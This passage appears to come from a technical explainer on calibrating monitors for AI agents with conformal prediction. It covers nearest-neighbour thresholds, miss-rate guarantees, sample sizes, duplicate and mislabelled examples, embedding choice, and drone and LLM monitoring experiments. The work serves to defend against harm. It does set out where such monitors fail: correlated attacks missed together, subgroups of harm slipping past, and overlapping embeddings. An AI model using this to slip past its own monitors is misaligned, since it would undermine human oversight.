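Consider a new case at 8 under the longer method, full conformal prediction. It is 1 away from the known case at 7, whose distance to its nearest neighbor falls from 4 to 1. The four known cases now have nearest-neighbor distances of 1, 1, 2 and 1, and the third smallest is 1. The new case's distance is also 1, so the method raises an alarm, as the fixed threshold does.

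The guaranteed coverage of 60% relies on each harmful case being equally likely to arrive last. Suppose there are five cases, at 0, 1, 3, 7 and 12. If the case at 12 comes last, the threshold is 2, as above, and the monitor misses it because its nearest neighbour is 5 away. If the case at 7 comes last, the other four have leave-one-out distances of 1, 1, 2 and 9, so the threshold is again 2, and the monitor misses it because its nearest neighbour is 4 away. The same calculation shows that the monitor catches the cases at 0, 1 and 3 when they come last, so it catches three of the five, which is exactly $k/(N+1)$.

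### How far coverage can exceed the target

If the fifth case is at 7.9 instead of 12, the same calculation shows that the monitor catches every case except the one at 3. Coverage is then 80%, although the target is still 60%. The extra coverage comes from a tie between the cases at 0 and 1. They are each other's nearest neighbours, so both have a score of 1, and a threshold that catches one also catches the other.

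Such ties are unavoidable with a symmetric distance, but they involve only two cases at a time as long as no two pairs of cases are exactly the same distance apart. Feldman and colleagues used this to prove an upper limit,

$$P\big(s(x_{N+1})\le r\big)\;\le\;\frac{k+1}{N+1}\;\le\;1-\varepsilon+\frac{2}{N+1}.$$

Split conformal prediction has $1/(N+1)$ in place of $2/(N+1)$, with $N$ counting only the calibration cases.

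For the company's 200 harmful steps and 5% target, $k=\lceil 201\times 0.95\rceil=191$. The threshold is the 191st smallest leave-one-out distance, which is the tenth largest. Coverage is between 191/201 and 192/201, so the miss rate is between 4.5% and 5.0%.

The guarantee is almost the same as the 4.95% from splitting the collection in half. But the monitor now searches 200 examples and bases its threshold on 200 distances, instead of 100 of each. The company could also set a target miss rate as low as 1 in 201, rather than 1 in 101.

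How much the threshold shrinks depends on how many independent ways the harmful steps vary. For data spread smoothly over $D$ dimensions, typical nearest-neighbour distances are proportional to $n^{-1/D}$, where $n$ is the number of examples to search. Doubling $n$ shortens them by about 29% in two dimensions but by only 7% in ten. Harmful steps probably vary in far fewer independent ways than the hundreds of coordinates in an embedding, but the company still shouldn't expect the extra references alone to remove many false alarms.

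Feldman and colleagues checked the limits by simulation. They drew 30 harmful points in a plane, built the alarm region for a 10% target miss rate, and measured its coverage on 1,000 new harmful points. Over 1,000 repetitions with fresh data, average coverage was between the proven limits of 90% and about 96.5%. It moved closer to 90% with 60 harmful points, and closer still with 120. Individual regions covered more or less than the average, as with any conformal method.

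### Where reusing examples can go wrong

The proof requires that adding an example to the collection never raises the score. The average distance to the five nearest examples also meets this requirement, so the same threshold rule limits misses for that score. The distance to the centre of the collection doesn't meet it, because a new example moves the centre closer to some cases and farther from others.

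Without this property, leaving out each example in turn may give no protection. For example, an artificial score could equal 0 when the collection has an odd number of examples and 1 when it has an even number. The company's leave-one-out scores each use 199 examples, so they are all 0, and the threshold is 0. A new step is scored against all 200 examples and gets a 1, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

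The same problem arises when predicting numbers. The jackknife trains a model with each example left out in turn and uses the errors on the missing examples to set the width of its prediction intervals. *Conditional validity and a fast approximation formula of full conformal prediction sets* (Amann, 2025) recounts earlier proofs that the jackknife's coverage is essentially zero for some unstable algorithms. The coverage of a modified version, the jackknife+, can fall to $1-2\alpha$ when the target is $1-\alpha$, or 90% instead of 95%. Full conformal prediction guarantees the target coverage on average for any algorithm. Amann also shows that the jackknife comes to match full conformal prediction as the data grow, provided that removing one example hardly changes the score. The nearest-neighbour result does not require that condition or a large sample.

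Some detectors that work on embeddings reuse their examples without such a proof. Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, study factory inspection systems that learn what a normal product looks like from as few as two photographs. Their detector finds the main directions in which the image features of the normal photographs vary, and scores a new photograph by how much of its features those directions don't capture. With four normal photographs, each calibration score comes from a model built from three of them, while each new photograph is scored by a model built from all four. The extra photograph can change the directions and so raise some scores. Thai and Nguyen therefore treat the ranks as an approximation to conformal p-values. After adding artificial noise to one collection of images, they measured a false-alarm rate of 34.1% against a target of 20%. The noise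 alone makes the new images differ from the calibration images, so this test can't show how much of the excess came from reusing the examples.

Duplicates are a more likely problem for the company. Suppose its agent tried each of 100 harmful actions twice, and reviewers stored both attempts. Every example would have a near copy, so almost all the leave-one-out distances would be close to zero, and the monitor would miss nearly every new incident. Random splitting would do less damage, because about half of the calibration steps would have their near copy in the calibration set rather than among the references. By a rough calculation, the miss rate for new incidents would be a little over 10%. With either method, the stored steps are not exchangeable with a step from a new incident, so the company should keep only one step from each incident. Feldman and colleagues did the equivalent by taking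 a single state from each unsafe flight.

The encoder also has to be trained on data other than the 200 harmful steps. If the company trained it to group those steps together, they would be closer to one another than a new harmful step would be to them. The proof still holds if the encoder was trained on other text or on the company's harmless steps.

### The shape of the alarm region

With a fixed threshold, the company can draw the 200 balls of its alarm region before the agent takes its first step. Feldman and colleagues used the same construction to represent physical obstacles for a real drone. From several thousand measured points on nearby surfaces, they chose 200 and drew balls around them large enough that together they contained about 95% of all the points. The planner then kept the drone outside the balls.

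Because all the balls share one radius, a few isolated examples can enlarge every ball. The company's radius is the tenth largest leave-one-out distance, so if ten harmful steps resemble nothing else in the collection, they set the size of all 200 balls. The same thing happens on a small scale in the example on the line, where the alarm region covers the whole gap between 3 and 7 even though nobody has seen harm there.

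Harmless examples can cut such gaps out of the region. The difference score, which subtracts the distance to the nearest harmless example, still fits the proof. The subtracted amount depends only on the case under examination, so Feldman and colleagues move it inside the minimum and define a new measure of dissimilarity,

$$\tilde d(x',x)=d(x',x)-\min_j d(y_j,x),$$

where the $y_j$ are the harmless examples. The difference score is then the smallest $\tilde d(x_i,x)$ over the harmful examples. This measure isn't symmetric and can be negative, but the four steps of the proof require neither symmetry nor positive values. The company computes the leave-one-out difference scores of its 200 harmful steps and takes the 191st smallest.

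Feldman and colleagues square the distances, which gives the region flat sides. A point $x$ belongs to the part of the region around harmful example $x_i$ if, for every harmless example $y_j$,

$$\|x_i-x\|^2-\|y_j-x\|^2\le r .$$

The term $\|x\|^2$ appears in both squares and cancels, leaving a linear inequality in $x$. So each harmless example removes the space on one side of a plane. The region left around each harmful example is a polyhedron, and the alarm region is the union of these polyhedra.

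Suppose the line also has harmless examples at 5 and 12. The squared leave-one-out distances of the harmful cases are 1, 1, 4 and 16, and their squared distances to the nearest harmless example are 25, 16, 4 and 4. The differences are −24, −15, 0 and 12, so the third smallest gives $r=0$. The monitor now raises an alarm wherever the nearest harmful example is at least as close as the nearest harmless one, which is at all points up to 4 and between 6 and 9.5. The harmless example at 5 no longer triggers an alarm. But a new case at −50 now does, because its nearest example is harmful, even though it is far from everything in both collections. It lies outside the balls around the harmful examples, so it would not have triggered an alarm before.

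Statistical theory gives a reason to expect fewer false alarms from the difference score. If we knew the probability densities of harmful and harmless cases, the best possible test would compare their ratio with a threshold. A crude way to estimate each density is to place a narrow bell curve on each known example and add up the curves. The nearest example dominates the sum at any point, so the logarithm of the estimate is roughly a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance to that example. The difference of squared distances therefore approximates the logarithm of the density ratio. This approximation may be poor with a few dozen examples in hundreds of dimensions, so experiments have to show whether the score reduces false alarms.

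Feldman and colleagues also state an upper limit on coverage for asymmetric measures, but its proof is doubtful. The proof sorts the harmful examples by how isolated they are, then treats all the distances to the most isolated ones as equally likely to be the smallest, as if the sorting had not happened. This problem does not affect the lower limit, which protects against misses.

### Tests on a simulated drone

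In the obstacle test described earlier, the difference score raised fewer false alarms than either simpler score. Each state of the drone was represented by nine numbers for its position, orientation and velocity. This embedding was trivial, so the test mainly evaluated the threshold rule. With 25 crashes in each set, the target miss rate could be set no lower than 1/26, or 3.8%.

The researchers reported crashes without warning as a share of all flights. If a share $\beta$ of flights crash, and the target is for at most a share $\varepsilon$ of those crashes to come without a warning, then on average at most $\varepsilon\beta$ of all flights should crash without one. For example, with a crash rate of 52% and a target of 20%, that limit is 10.4% of flights.

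In one trial with the 20% target, where any alarm stopped the flight, none of the 50 flights crashed. At the full 10.4% rate, about five would have crashed. Calibration sets vary, so the researchers may have drawn a favourable one. The monitor also checks every state leading up to a crash, not just the last, and an alarm at any of them stops the flight.

Feldman and colleagues then compared the difference score with three standard classifiers trained on the same flights: a random forest (a vote among many decision trees), a support vector machine (which finds the boundary with the widest margin between two groups) and a neural network. They trained each classifier with and without extra weight on the rarer group. A classifier trained on all the data gives a single combination of misses and false alarms, so users can't choose the miss rate. To let them choose it, the researchers split the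 crashes, using 15 to train the classifiers and ten to calibrate them.

The nearest-neighbour monitor raised fewer false alarms than every calibrated classifier except the weighted random forest, which performed about as well. But the monitor used all 25 crashes both as reference examples and to set the threshold, while the classifiers had only 15 to train on, so the result doesn't show that nearest neighbours make a better classifier. A company with 25 harmful examples would still have to choose between using them all in a monitor and splitting them to train and calibrate a classifier. With a classifier, it would also have to tune settings such as the depth of the decision trees.

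### Camera images and four embeddings

The second drone test is closer to monitoring a language model, because safety depended on human judgement and the raw data were images. A neural network steered a simulated drone towards a gate using camera images that a simulator built from photographs of a real room. The researchers recorded 200 flights. One researcher watched the videos and stopped the 45 flights that seemed unlikely to pass through the gate. The image at the moment of each stop became a harmful example.

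Each image had 50 by 50 pixels in three colours, or 7,500 numbers. The researchers tried four ways of turning it into a more useful vector:

- Principal component analysis (PCA) keeps the directions in which the images vary most.
- Kernel PCA does the same after a nonlinear transformation.
- An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to compress an image and reconstruct it.
- CLIP is an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of captioned pictures.

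They fitted the first three encoders to safe flights only, so none of the four had seen the unsafe flights. In each of 20 repetitions, they built the monitor from 30 unsafe and 100 safe flights picked at random, then tested it on the remaining 15 unsafe and 55 safe ones.

| Embedding | Average miss rate | False alarms | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| PCA | below target | among the fewest | 4.9 ms |
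| Kernel PCA | below target | among the fewest | 23.8 ms |
| Autoencoder | below target | more | 0.4 ms |
| CLIP | below target | more | 3.0 ms |

The miss rate stayed below the target with all four embeddings, as the theory predicts for any encoder that has not seen the harmful examples. The number of false alarms depended on the embedding, and the simplest methods produced the fewest. Feldman and colleagues attribute this to the small amount of data, which may not have been enough to train an autoencoder, and suggest larger models could do better with more flights. CLIP needed no training on the flights, but its general-purpose features separated good approaches from bad ones less well than features fitted to this room and gate.

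For one fitted monitor, the researchers also tracked the conformal p-value during flight, computing it from the leave-one-out distances with the formula for $p_{\text{harmful}}$. The p-value stayed low while one drone flew through the gate and rose as another drifted above the gate.

One person judged all 200 flights, which took place in one room, and the researchers shuffled them before each split, so the flights were almost certainly exchangeable. The monitor's target was the judge's opinion, so a 5% miss rate means that the monitor fails to raise an alarm on at most 5% of the flights the judge would have stopped, whether or not the drone would have missed the gate.

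### An aircraft test with a different best embedding

A later experiment gave a different ranking of embeddings. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (Feldman, Harp and colleagues, 2025) applied the same threshold rule to simulated test flights of an aircraft whose exact behaviour the pilot doesn't know. In each run, the pilot applies the rudder one way for one second, then the other way for one second. A run becomes unsafe if sideways acceleration reaches 0.5 g, and the monitor must raise the alarm at least a quarter of a second before that.

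The researchers built monitors from ten sets of 50 unsafe runs and tested them on 500 runs. Each monitor received the last three readings of six quantities, 18 numbers in all. Their preferred embedding was a linear model, fitted to safe runs, that forecast the six quantities a quarter of a second ahead. They compared it with the 18 raw numbers and with PCA, which reduced the 18 numbers to six.

With the nearest-neighbour score, miss rates again stayed below the target for every embedding. The forecast raised fewer false alarms than the raw numbers. PCA did poorly, although it had been among the best methods for the camera images. It preserves whatever varies most in the recorded data, which may not be what distinguishes a run that is about to become unsafe.

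One alternative beat the nearest-neighbour score. It ignored the stored examples and used the forecast sideways acceleration as the score, with a conformal threshold. Its measured miss rate slightly exceeded the target, which the researchers attributed to averaging over only ten sets of runs. They could use this score because they had a formula for what counts as unsafe. The company has no such formula for a harmful email or deletion, so its monitor has to rely on examples and on an embedding that places new harm near them.

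## What exactly does the guarantee promise, and how many examples does it need?

A 5% limit on misses can hold on average over all the calibration sets the company might have collected, with high confidence for the set it did collect, or separately for each kind of harm. Conformal calibration can achieve the average limit with as few as 19 examples, but the stronger limits need more. Without further assumptions, no useful monitor can guarantee a limit for every individual case.

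### How far one calibration can be from the average

When the company splits its 200 examples in half and uses the 96th smallest calibration distance as its threshold, its miss rate averages 4.95% across possible calibration sets. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call this kind of guarantee marginal coverage. But the company calibrates only once. If its 100 calibration steps include too few of the harmful steps that are far from the reference examples, the threshold will be too small, and the monitor will miss more than 5% of harmful steps until someone recalibrates it.

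A limit on the average miss rate still allows extreme variation between calibrations. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, point out that a method could meet a 5% limit by catching every case after 95% of calibrations and none after the other 5%.

The error rate of split conformal prediction varies much less than that. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) shows how much it varies when the calibration cases are independent.

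1. Let $q$ be the distance that a share $p$ of all harmful steps exceed.
2. The true miss rate is above $p$ exactly when the threshold is below $q$.
3. The threshold is the fifth largest calibration distance, so it is below $q$ exactly when at most four of the 100 calibration steps are farther away than $q$.
4. Each calibration step is farther away than $q$ with probability $p$, so

$$P(\text{miss rate}>p)=\sum_{j=0}^{4}\binom{100}{j}\,p^{j}(1-p)^{100-j}.$$

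The sum is 0.44 for $p=0.05$ and 0.02 for $p=0.10$, so the true miss rate is above 5% after about 44% of calibrations and above 10% after about 2%. The calibration data would not reveal an unlucky draw, because four of the 100 steps are beyond the threshold every time.

Angelopoulos and Bates state the same result in terms of coverage, which follows a Beta distribution (one of a family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1). Here the distribution is Beta(96, 5), with a mean of 96/101. The middle 90% of calibrations give miss rates between about 2.0% and 8.9%.

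More calibration data narrow this range, but the miss rate still lands above the target nearly half the time. With 1,000 calibration steps, it would exceed 5% after about 48% of calibrations, but 6.5% after only about 2%. Angelopoulos and Bates consider 1,000 cases enough for most purposes.

### A limit for the calibration set in hand

The company may prefer a threshold that keeps the true miss rate at or below 5% in at least 95% of calibrations. Bian and Barber trace such thresholds to Wilks's 1941 work on tolerance limits.

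The most cautious threshold the data can supply is the largest calibration distance. Even this is too small if all $n$ calibration steps happen to come from the nearest $1-\varepsilon$ of harmful steps, which has probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. To keep that probability at or below $\delta$, the company needs

$$n\;\ge\;\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-\varepsilon)} .$$

Gao uses the same formula for false alarms. A limit that holds on average requires $1/(n+1)\le\varepsilon$, so it takes about a third as many examples as a limit that holds with 95% confidence.

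| Target miss rate | Examples for the average limit | Examples for 95% confidence | Examples for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 29 | 44 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 | 459 |

A company with only 19 calibration steps can truthfully say that its average miss rate is 5%. But its true miss rate has a 38% chance of being above 5% and a 14% chance of being above 10%.

At these minimum sizes, the most distant harmful step sets the threshold, so one odd case can cause many false alarms. To keep 95% confidence in a 5% limit, the company needs 93 calibration steps if it leaves out one and 124 if it leaves out two. With its 100 steps it can leave out one, so the threshold moves from the 96th smallest distance to the 99th. The average miss rate falls to 2%, but false alarms will rise depending on how many harmless steps lie between the two distances.

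Vovk also gives a simpler formula, which adds $\sqrt{\ln(1/\delta)/2n}$ to the target. With 100 steps and 95% confidence, it adds 12 percentage points to a 5% target, giving a limit of 17%. The exact calculation gives 8.9% for the same threshold, so the simpler formula is a poor choice for a small calibration set.

All of these calculations multiply the probabilities of separate cases, so the cases have to be independent. Gao notes that exchangeability alone is enough for a guarantee about the average but not for a high-confidence limit.

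The leave-one-out method has no comparable formula because its distances are not independent. Examples that are each other's nearest neighbours share one distance. Bian and Barber proved that full conformal prediction cannot guarantee a high-confidence limit for every algorithm. For any sample size of at least two, they construct an algorithm that predicts numbers and whose coverage can collapse on an unlucky data set. However, when the target is 5%, their lower bound on the probability of a collapse is above zero only for samples of more than about 170,000. Their algorithm is also not a nearest-neighbour search.

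*Algorithmic stability implies training-conditional coverage for distribution-free prediction methods* (2023) is more encouraging. It shows that if the algorithm is stable, meaning roughly that a few extra examples hardly change its results, a slightly enlarged full conformal set regains the high-confidence limit as the data grow. The nearest-neighbour distance seems likely to be stable, because one more example changes a new step's score only if it becomes that step's nearest neighbour, and the chance of that is about 1 in 200. In Feldman and colleagues' simulations, coverage generally stayed close to the target from one data set to the next. Still, a company that has to state a confidence level should split its examples and use the exact calculation.

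### Losses that are not all-or-nothing

So far every miss has counted the same, but leaking a password may be far worse than deleting a draft. *Conformal risk control* extends the average limit to any loss that can only fall as the threshold rises. If $\hat R(r)$ is the average loss on the $n$ calibration cases at threshold $r$, and $B$ is the largest possible loss, the company uses the smallest $r$ for which

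$$\frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(r)+\frac{B}{n+1}\;\le\;\varepsilon .$$

The expected loss on the next case is then at most $\varepsilon$. Adding $B/(n+1)$ amounts to assigning the unseen case the worst possible loss. If the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch, the rule requires $(m+1)/(n+1)\le\varepsilon$, where $m$ is the number of missed calibration cases. With 100 cases and a 5% limit, $m$ can be at most four, so the threshold is again the 96th smallest distance.

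Suppose the company assigns a loss of 1 to a serious miss and 0.2 to a minor one. The total loss on the 100 calibration steps can be at most 4.05, so the rule allows four serious misses, 20 minor ones, or two serious and ten minor ones. Other losses also work, and *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) gives the example of an item with several correct labels, where the loss is the share of those labels that a prediction leaves out.

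The guarantee requires that the loss never rise with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022), which introduced the method, shows that without this requirement the expected loss can come arbitrarily close to the worst possible value. A company would run into this problem if it included false alarms in the loss, because they rise with the threshold. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) describes how to restore the limit by replacing the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. This wouldn't help the company, because the highest threshold flags everything, so the new loss would count every harmless step as a false alarm whatever the threshold.

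*Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) gives the general form of the high-confidence limit, the upper-confidence-bound method. For each threshold, the method calculates a bound that the true expected loss exceeds with probability at most $\delta$. It then picks the smallest threshold for which the bound is below the target there and at every higher threshold. When each example is simply missed or caught, the paper recommends the exact binomial bound. With one miss in 100, the 95% bound is 4.7%, and with two it is 6.2%, which is why the company could leave out only one calibration step.

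In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared the two methods on language models solving mathematics problems. A second model scored each step of a solution, and the monitor raised an alarm when a score fell below the threshold. They calibrated the threshold mainly to limit false alarms. Both methods stayed within their respective limits, and conformal risk control caught more of the incorrect solutions because its threshold was less cautious.

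Uddin and Bauer (2026) found a similar trade-off with text embeddings in *Conformal LLM Routing with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees*. Their program uses a query's embedding to decide whether a cheap language model can answer it. They wanted at most 30% of the queries sent to the cheap model to be ones it got wrong and an expensive model got right. On school mathematics, with a threshold chosen to meet that limit with 90% confidence, the program sent 37% of queries to the cheap model, and 28.0% of those went wrong in this way. With a threshold tuned on validation data, it sent 60%, and 31.7% of those went wrong.

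That comparison used a single split of the data. The guarantee also depends on the error rate falling steadily as the threshold rises. The program takes the lowest of many thresholds that pass the test, so one could otherwise pass by luck. Uddin and Bauer found that the error rate did fall in over 99% of steps.

Their limit also applies to a different share from the company's. Applied to the company, it would limit the share of steps without an alarm that are harmful. If 0.2% of steps are harmful, that share would stay below 5% even if the monitor never raised an alarm.

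### When the misses are all of one kind

Suppose 4% of the company's harmful steps are fraudulent payments, and the monitor misses all of them along with 1% of everything else. The overall miss rate is 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.01, or 4.96%, which is within the limit. Conformal calibration can easily produce this result. A set of 100 calibration steps would include about four fraudulent payments, and if those are the farthest from the reference examples, the threshold leaves out exactly those four.

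Vovk found a milder imbalance in a set of 4,601 spam and ordinary emails. With a 5% target across all messages, the error rate averaged 5.75% over eight runs, but it was 9.06% for spam and 3.64% for ordinary email. Calibrating each group separately brought the rates to 5.15% and 5.10%. False-alarm rates can also vary by task. One of Gao's agent monitors had a false-alarm rate of 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging service Slack, although these figures are based on only two false alarms.

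The company can fix this by calibrating each kind of harm separately. If it sorts harmful steps into six categories, it needs 19 examples of each to meet the 5% limit on average, or 114 in all. To be 95% confident that the limit holds in any given category, it needs 59 per category, or 354. To be 95% confident that all six limits hold at once, it can allow each category a failure probability of 0.05/6, which requires 94 examples per category, or 564. Vovk advises against categories with fewer than about 100 examples. Rare harms are the main obstacle. If a category makes up 1% of harm, a company that samples harmful steps at random would need about 1,900 of them to find 19 from that category.

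A new step doesn't come labeled with a category of harm, so the monitor can compare it with every category, using a separate threshold for each, and raise an alarm if any comparison indicates harm. A harmful step then triggers its own category's alarm with probability at least 95%, and the other comparisons can only increase the chance of an alarm. But each new category also adds false alarms, even if the company has plenty of examples of it.

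This complication disappears for groups the monitor can recognise, such as steps that use the email tool, because it can apply the threshold for that tool. When groups overlap, *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) uses the most cautious threshold among the groups a case belongs to, with a small correction.

### Why the limit cannot hold at every point

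The company might want a limit for every harmful step, however unusual. Vovk, using a version of a lemma by Lei and Wasserman, proved that no useful method can guarantee such a limit without assumptions about the data.

Perhaps one harmful step in a million falls very close to a point where the monitor stays silent. A collection of 200 examples would almost certainly contain none of these steps, so it would look the same whether or not they exist. To guarantee 95% coverage at that point, the monitor therefore has to raise an alarm there with a probability of about 95%. The same reasoning applies to nearly every other point, including those where all the steps are harmless, so the monitor could do no better than raise alarms at random 95% of the time.

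A weaker requirement is that the limit hold in every group that makes up at least 10% of harmful steps, without naming the groups in advance. Suppose the monitor misses 1% of all harmful steps. A group containing all the missed steps and nine times as many caught ones would make up 10% of harmful steps and have a 10% miss rate. To keep the miss rate at or below 5% in every such group, the monitor can miss at most 0.5% of harmful steps overall. Barber and colleagues proved that, in general, methods can do essentially no better than tightening the overall limit in this way. The company's 200 examples are just enough to guarantee a miss rate of at most 0.5% on average, with the largest leave-one-out distance as the threshold. To guarantee that limit with 95% confidence, the company would need 598 calibration steps.

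Requiring the guarantee to hold only for groups of similar cases doesn't necessarily help in an embedding space. Barber and colleagues considered every ball that holds a large enough share of cases, and showed that with $n$ examples the same obstacle remains if the space has at least $2n+1$ dimensions. For 200 examples that means 401 dimensions, and the encoder Uddin and Bauer used produces embeddings with 768. The theorem is about predicting a numerical outcome and assumes the data spread through all the dimensions, which embeddings may not do.

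A short list of groups chosen in advance is still feasible. *Conditional predictive inference with $L^k$-coverage control* (2025) reviews other compromises, including one by Zhang and Candès that gives an approximate limit by assuming the scores come from a mixture of distributions.

### What counts as one example

All these sample sizes apply only to independent examples. Suppose the company has 20 incidents and asks a language model to write five versions of each, giving 100 calibration steps. If the versions of an incident all have nearly the same distance from the reference examples, the company has in effect measured only 20 distances. The exact calculation for 100 steps would give at least 95% confidence in a 5% limit, but the true confidence is $1-0.95^{20}$, or 64%.

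A dataset can have many rows but few independent examples. In Gao's audit of agent monitors, the test runs of one browser agent supplied 2,237 rows, but the calibration data contained only 23 independent task templates without harm. Limiting false alarms to 10% with 95% confidence requires at least 29, so the monitor set no threshold.

Near-duplicates do more damage when they occur on both sides of a comparison, because they make the threshold too small. This happens with a leave-one-out threshold even if only some of the stored steps have near copies. Suppose half of the 200 examples do, so their leave-one-out distances are almost zero. The threshold is still the tenth largest distance, but only the other 100 distances indicate how far a new incident is likely to be from the stored examples, so the miss rate for new incidents is about 10%. If a share $d$ of the examples have near copies,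 the miss rate is roughly $\varepsilon/(1-d)$, as long as this is below 1.

Published data sets contain such overlaps too. In one that Gao used, 207 of the 969 test requests also appeared in the official training set, and 52 of them were in Gao's calibration data. Removing the repeated requests lowered the share of positive cases that the activation monitor caught at the 5% setting only slightly, from 71.9% to 70.7%. But that monitor was a trained classifier, and a nearest-neighbour search depends much more directly on copies.

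The company should group examples by where they came from, not by how similar they look. If 50 employees separately receive the same scam and the agent falls for it each time, those are 50 real incidents, and similar ones will probably follow. Deleting the repeats because they are close together would make harmful steps look more varied than they are and inflate the threshold. But if a reviewer wrote 50 versions of one scam, they should count as one example. A miss rate calculated from real incidents is the share of incidents missed, so common scams affect it more than rare ones.

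### Wrong and disputed labels

As with the drone flights, the guarantee applies to the steps that reviewers marked as harmful. Suppose a share $w$ of these steps are actually harmless. If the monitor misses at most 5% of the marked steps, it misses at most $0.05/(1-w)$ of the truly harmful ones among them, since every missed step could be truly harmful. If one mark in five is wrong, this limit is 6.25%. More often, the wrongly marked steps will be far from the real harm, so they will raise the distance threshold and cause false alarms instead.

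Harm that reviewers did not notice is a more serious problem. If reviewers recognise 80% of harmful steps and the monitor misses 5% of those, it might still miss all of the remaining 20%. The overall miss rate would then be 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2, or 24%. A larger calibration set from the same reviewers would not reveal this. The company could estimate how much harm the reviewers overlooked by having more careful reviewers re-examine a random sample of unmarked steps, although with a base rate of 0.2% the sample would have to be large.

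People sometimes disagree about what counts as harmful. Feldman and colleagues give the example of people who tolerate different speeds from a drone flying near them, and note that a cautious labeller produces a cautious monitor. A company with several reviewers could count a step as harmful if any of them objects. That would broaden the definition of harm and probably cause more false alarms. The company could also use conformal risk control with a graded loss, so that missing a step that two of three reviewers called harmful counts as a loss of two-thirds. Uddin and Bauer acknowledge a similar weakness in their yes-or-no labels, which treat an answer with a small error the same as a completely wrong one.

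### Misses that come together

A 5% miss rate doesn't determine how the misses are spread over time. Suppose the company has 20 harmful steps a week. If they are unrelated, the monitor misses one a week on average, and it misses five or more in only about 0.3% of weeks. But if each week's 20 steps are copies of one attack, the monitor catches all of them in 95% of weeks and misses all of them in the other 5%. The average is the same, but a company that could repair the damage from one miss might not cope with 20. (Repeated chances to raise an alarm within one task need a separate calculation.)

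Adding a second monitor may not help much if it uses the same embedding and similar examples, because the two will probably miss many of the same steps. If each monitor misses 5% of harmful steps, together they miss 0.25% if their misses are independent, but still 5% in the worst case, where both miss exactly the same steps.

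## What depends on the embedding, and what happens when it changes?

The company can calibrate its monitor with a poor encoder and still miss at most 5% of harmful steps on average, because the rank argument works for any distance fixed in advance. A better encoder reduces false alarms. The guarantee doesn't carry over to another version of the encoder, because the threshold was calibrated on vectors from the original version.

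### How overlap limits any monitor

If harmful and harmless vectors have the same distribution, every score performs as badly as the random numbers in Luo and colleagues' test. An alarm region that catches 95% of harmful work also flags 95% of harmless work, whatever the region's shape.

Between this case and perfect separation, the total variation distance gives the limit. It is the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to the same event, from 0 to 1. If $P$ is the distribution of harmful vectors, $Q$ that of harmless ones and $A$ the alarm region, then $P(A)-Q(A)$ can't exceed $\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$. A monitor that misses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of harm therefore has a false-alarm rate of

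$$Q(A)\;\ge\;1-\varepsilon-\mathrm{TV}(P,Q).$$

With a 5% target for missed harm, a total variation distance of 0.5 means a false alarm rate of at least 45%. To reduce that rate to 2%, the company needs a distance of at least 0.93. No score or trained classifier that uses the same vectors can beat this limit. The company would have to change what the vectors contain, by choosing another encoder, another layer or a longer stretch of text.

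A monitor can also do much worse than the best possible monitor using the same embeddings. In *A Safe Prototype Is Not a Safety Direction*, Kadadekar (2026) used three public collections of chatbot responses and four encoders to test a simple rule that scores a response by its cosine similarity to the average embedding of known safe responses. Kadadekar set each threshold from the scores of unsafe responses, aiming to let 5% of them through, and on new data between 3.7% and 7.0% got through. But the rule accepted only 0.4% to 8.2% of the safe responses, and the rest were false alarms.

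The vectors did contain some information about safety. A score based on the difference between the average safe and average unsafe embeddings accepted 7% to 29% of safe responses at the same target, so its false-alarm rate was still at least 71%. A trained linear classifier ranked the responses better than similarity to the safe average did, with an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.86 compared with 0.36 to 0.55.

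The rule failed because the safe average, $\mu_s$, and the unsafe average, $\mu_u$, pointed in nearly the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.825 to 0.999. For vectors of length one, the average score is $\|\mu_s\|$ for safe responses and $\mu_u\cdot\mu_s/\|\mu_s\|$ for unsafe ones, which can easily be larger. If $\mu_s$ is (0.8, 0) and $\mu_u$ is (0.85, 0.2), the average scores are 0.80 and 0.85, so unsafe responses are, on average, more similar to the safe average than safe responses are. As in Liang and colleagues' simulation with 1,000 dimensions, safe examples alone can't reveal this reversal.

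### What a 2% false-alarm rate costs

In the company's week, only 19 of 518 alarms were real, and the proportion of real alarms is lower where harm is rarer. Suppose a chatbot produces a million outputs, 100 of them harmful, and its monitor misses 5% of the harmful outputs and flags 2% of the harmless ones.

| | Outputs | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 100 | 95 |
| Harmless | 999,900 | 19,998 |
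| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,093 |

About one alarm in 210 is real. At a minute each, checking them all would take 335 hours.

An alarm multiplies the odds that an output is harmful by the catch rate divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.95/0.02 = 47.5. That is strong evidence, but the odds before the alarm were only 1 to 9,999, so most alarms are still false. Catching all 100 harmful outputs would raise the multiplier only to 50. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,500.

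*ConformalGuard* (2026) makes the same point about email screening, where a false-alarm rate of 1% can send 500 legitimate emails a day to analysts. It therefore uses conformal calibration to limit false alarms instead of misses. In a test of three language-model classifiers with a 1% target, other ways of setting the threshold gave false-alarm rates that were off by about 1.2 percentage points on average, and in one case the rate was 3.0 points too high. The conformal thresholds kept the rate within the target.

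A monitor with many false alarms can still be useful as a first filter. It reduces the million outputs to about 20,000, which a slower and more accurate model might be able to check. But if each stage misses 5% of the harmful outputs it receives, the two together miss 9.75%. To stay within 5% overall, each stage would need a limit of about 2.5%.

### When nearness follows topic or style

Much of a text's meaning is its topic, so an encoder may place a careful answer about poisons closer to a harmful answer about poisons than to a careful answer about tax.

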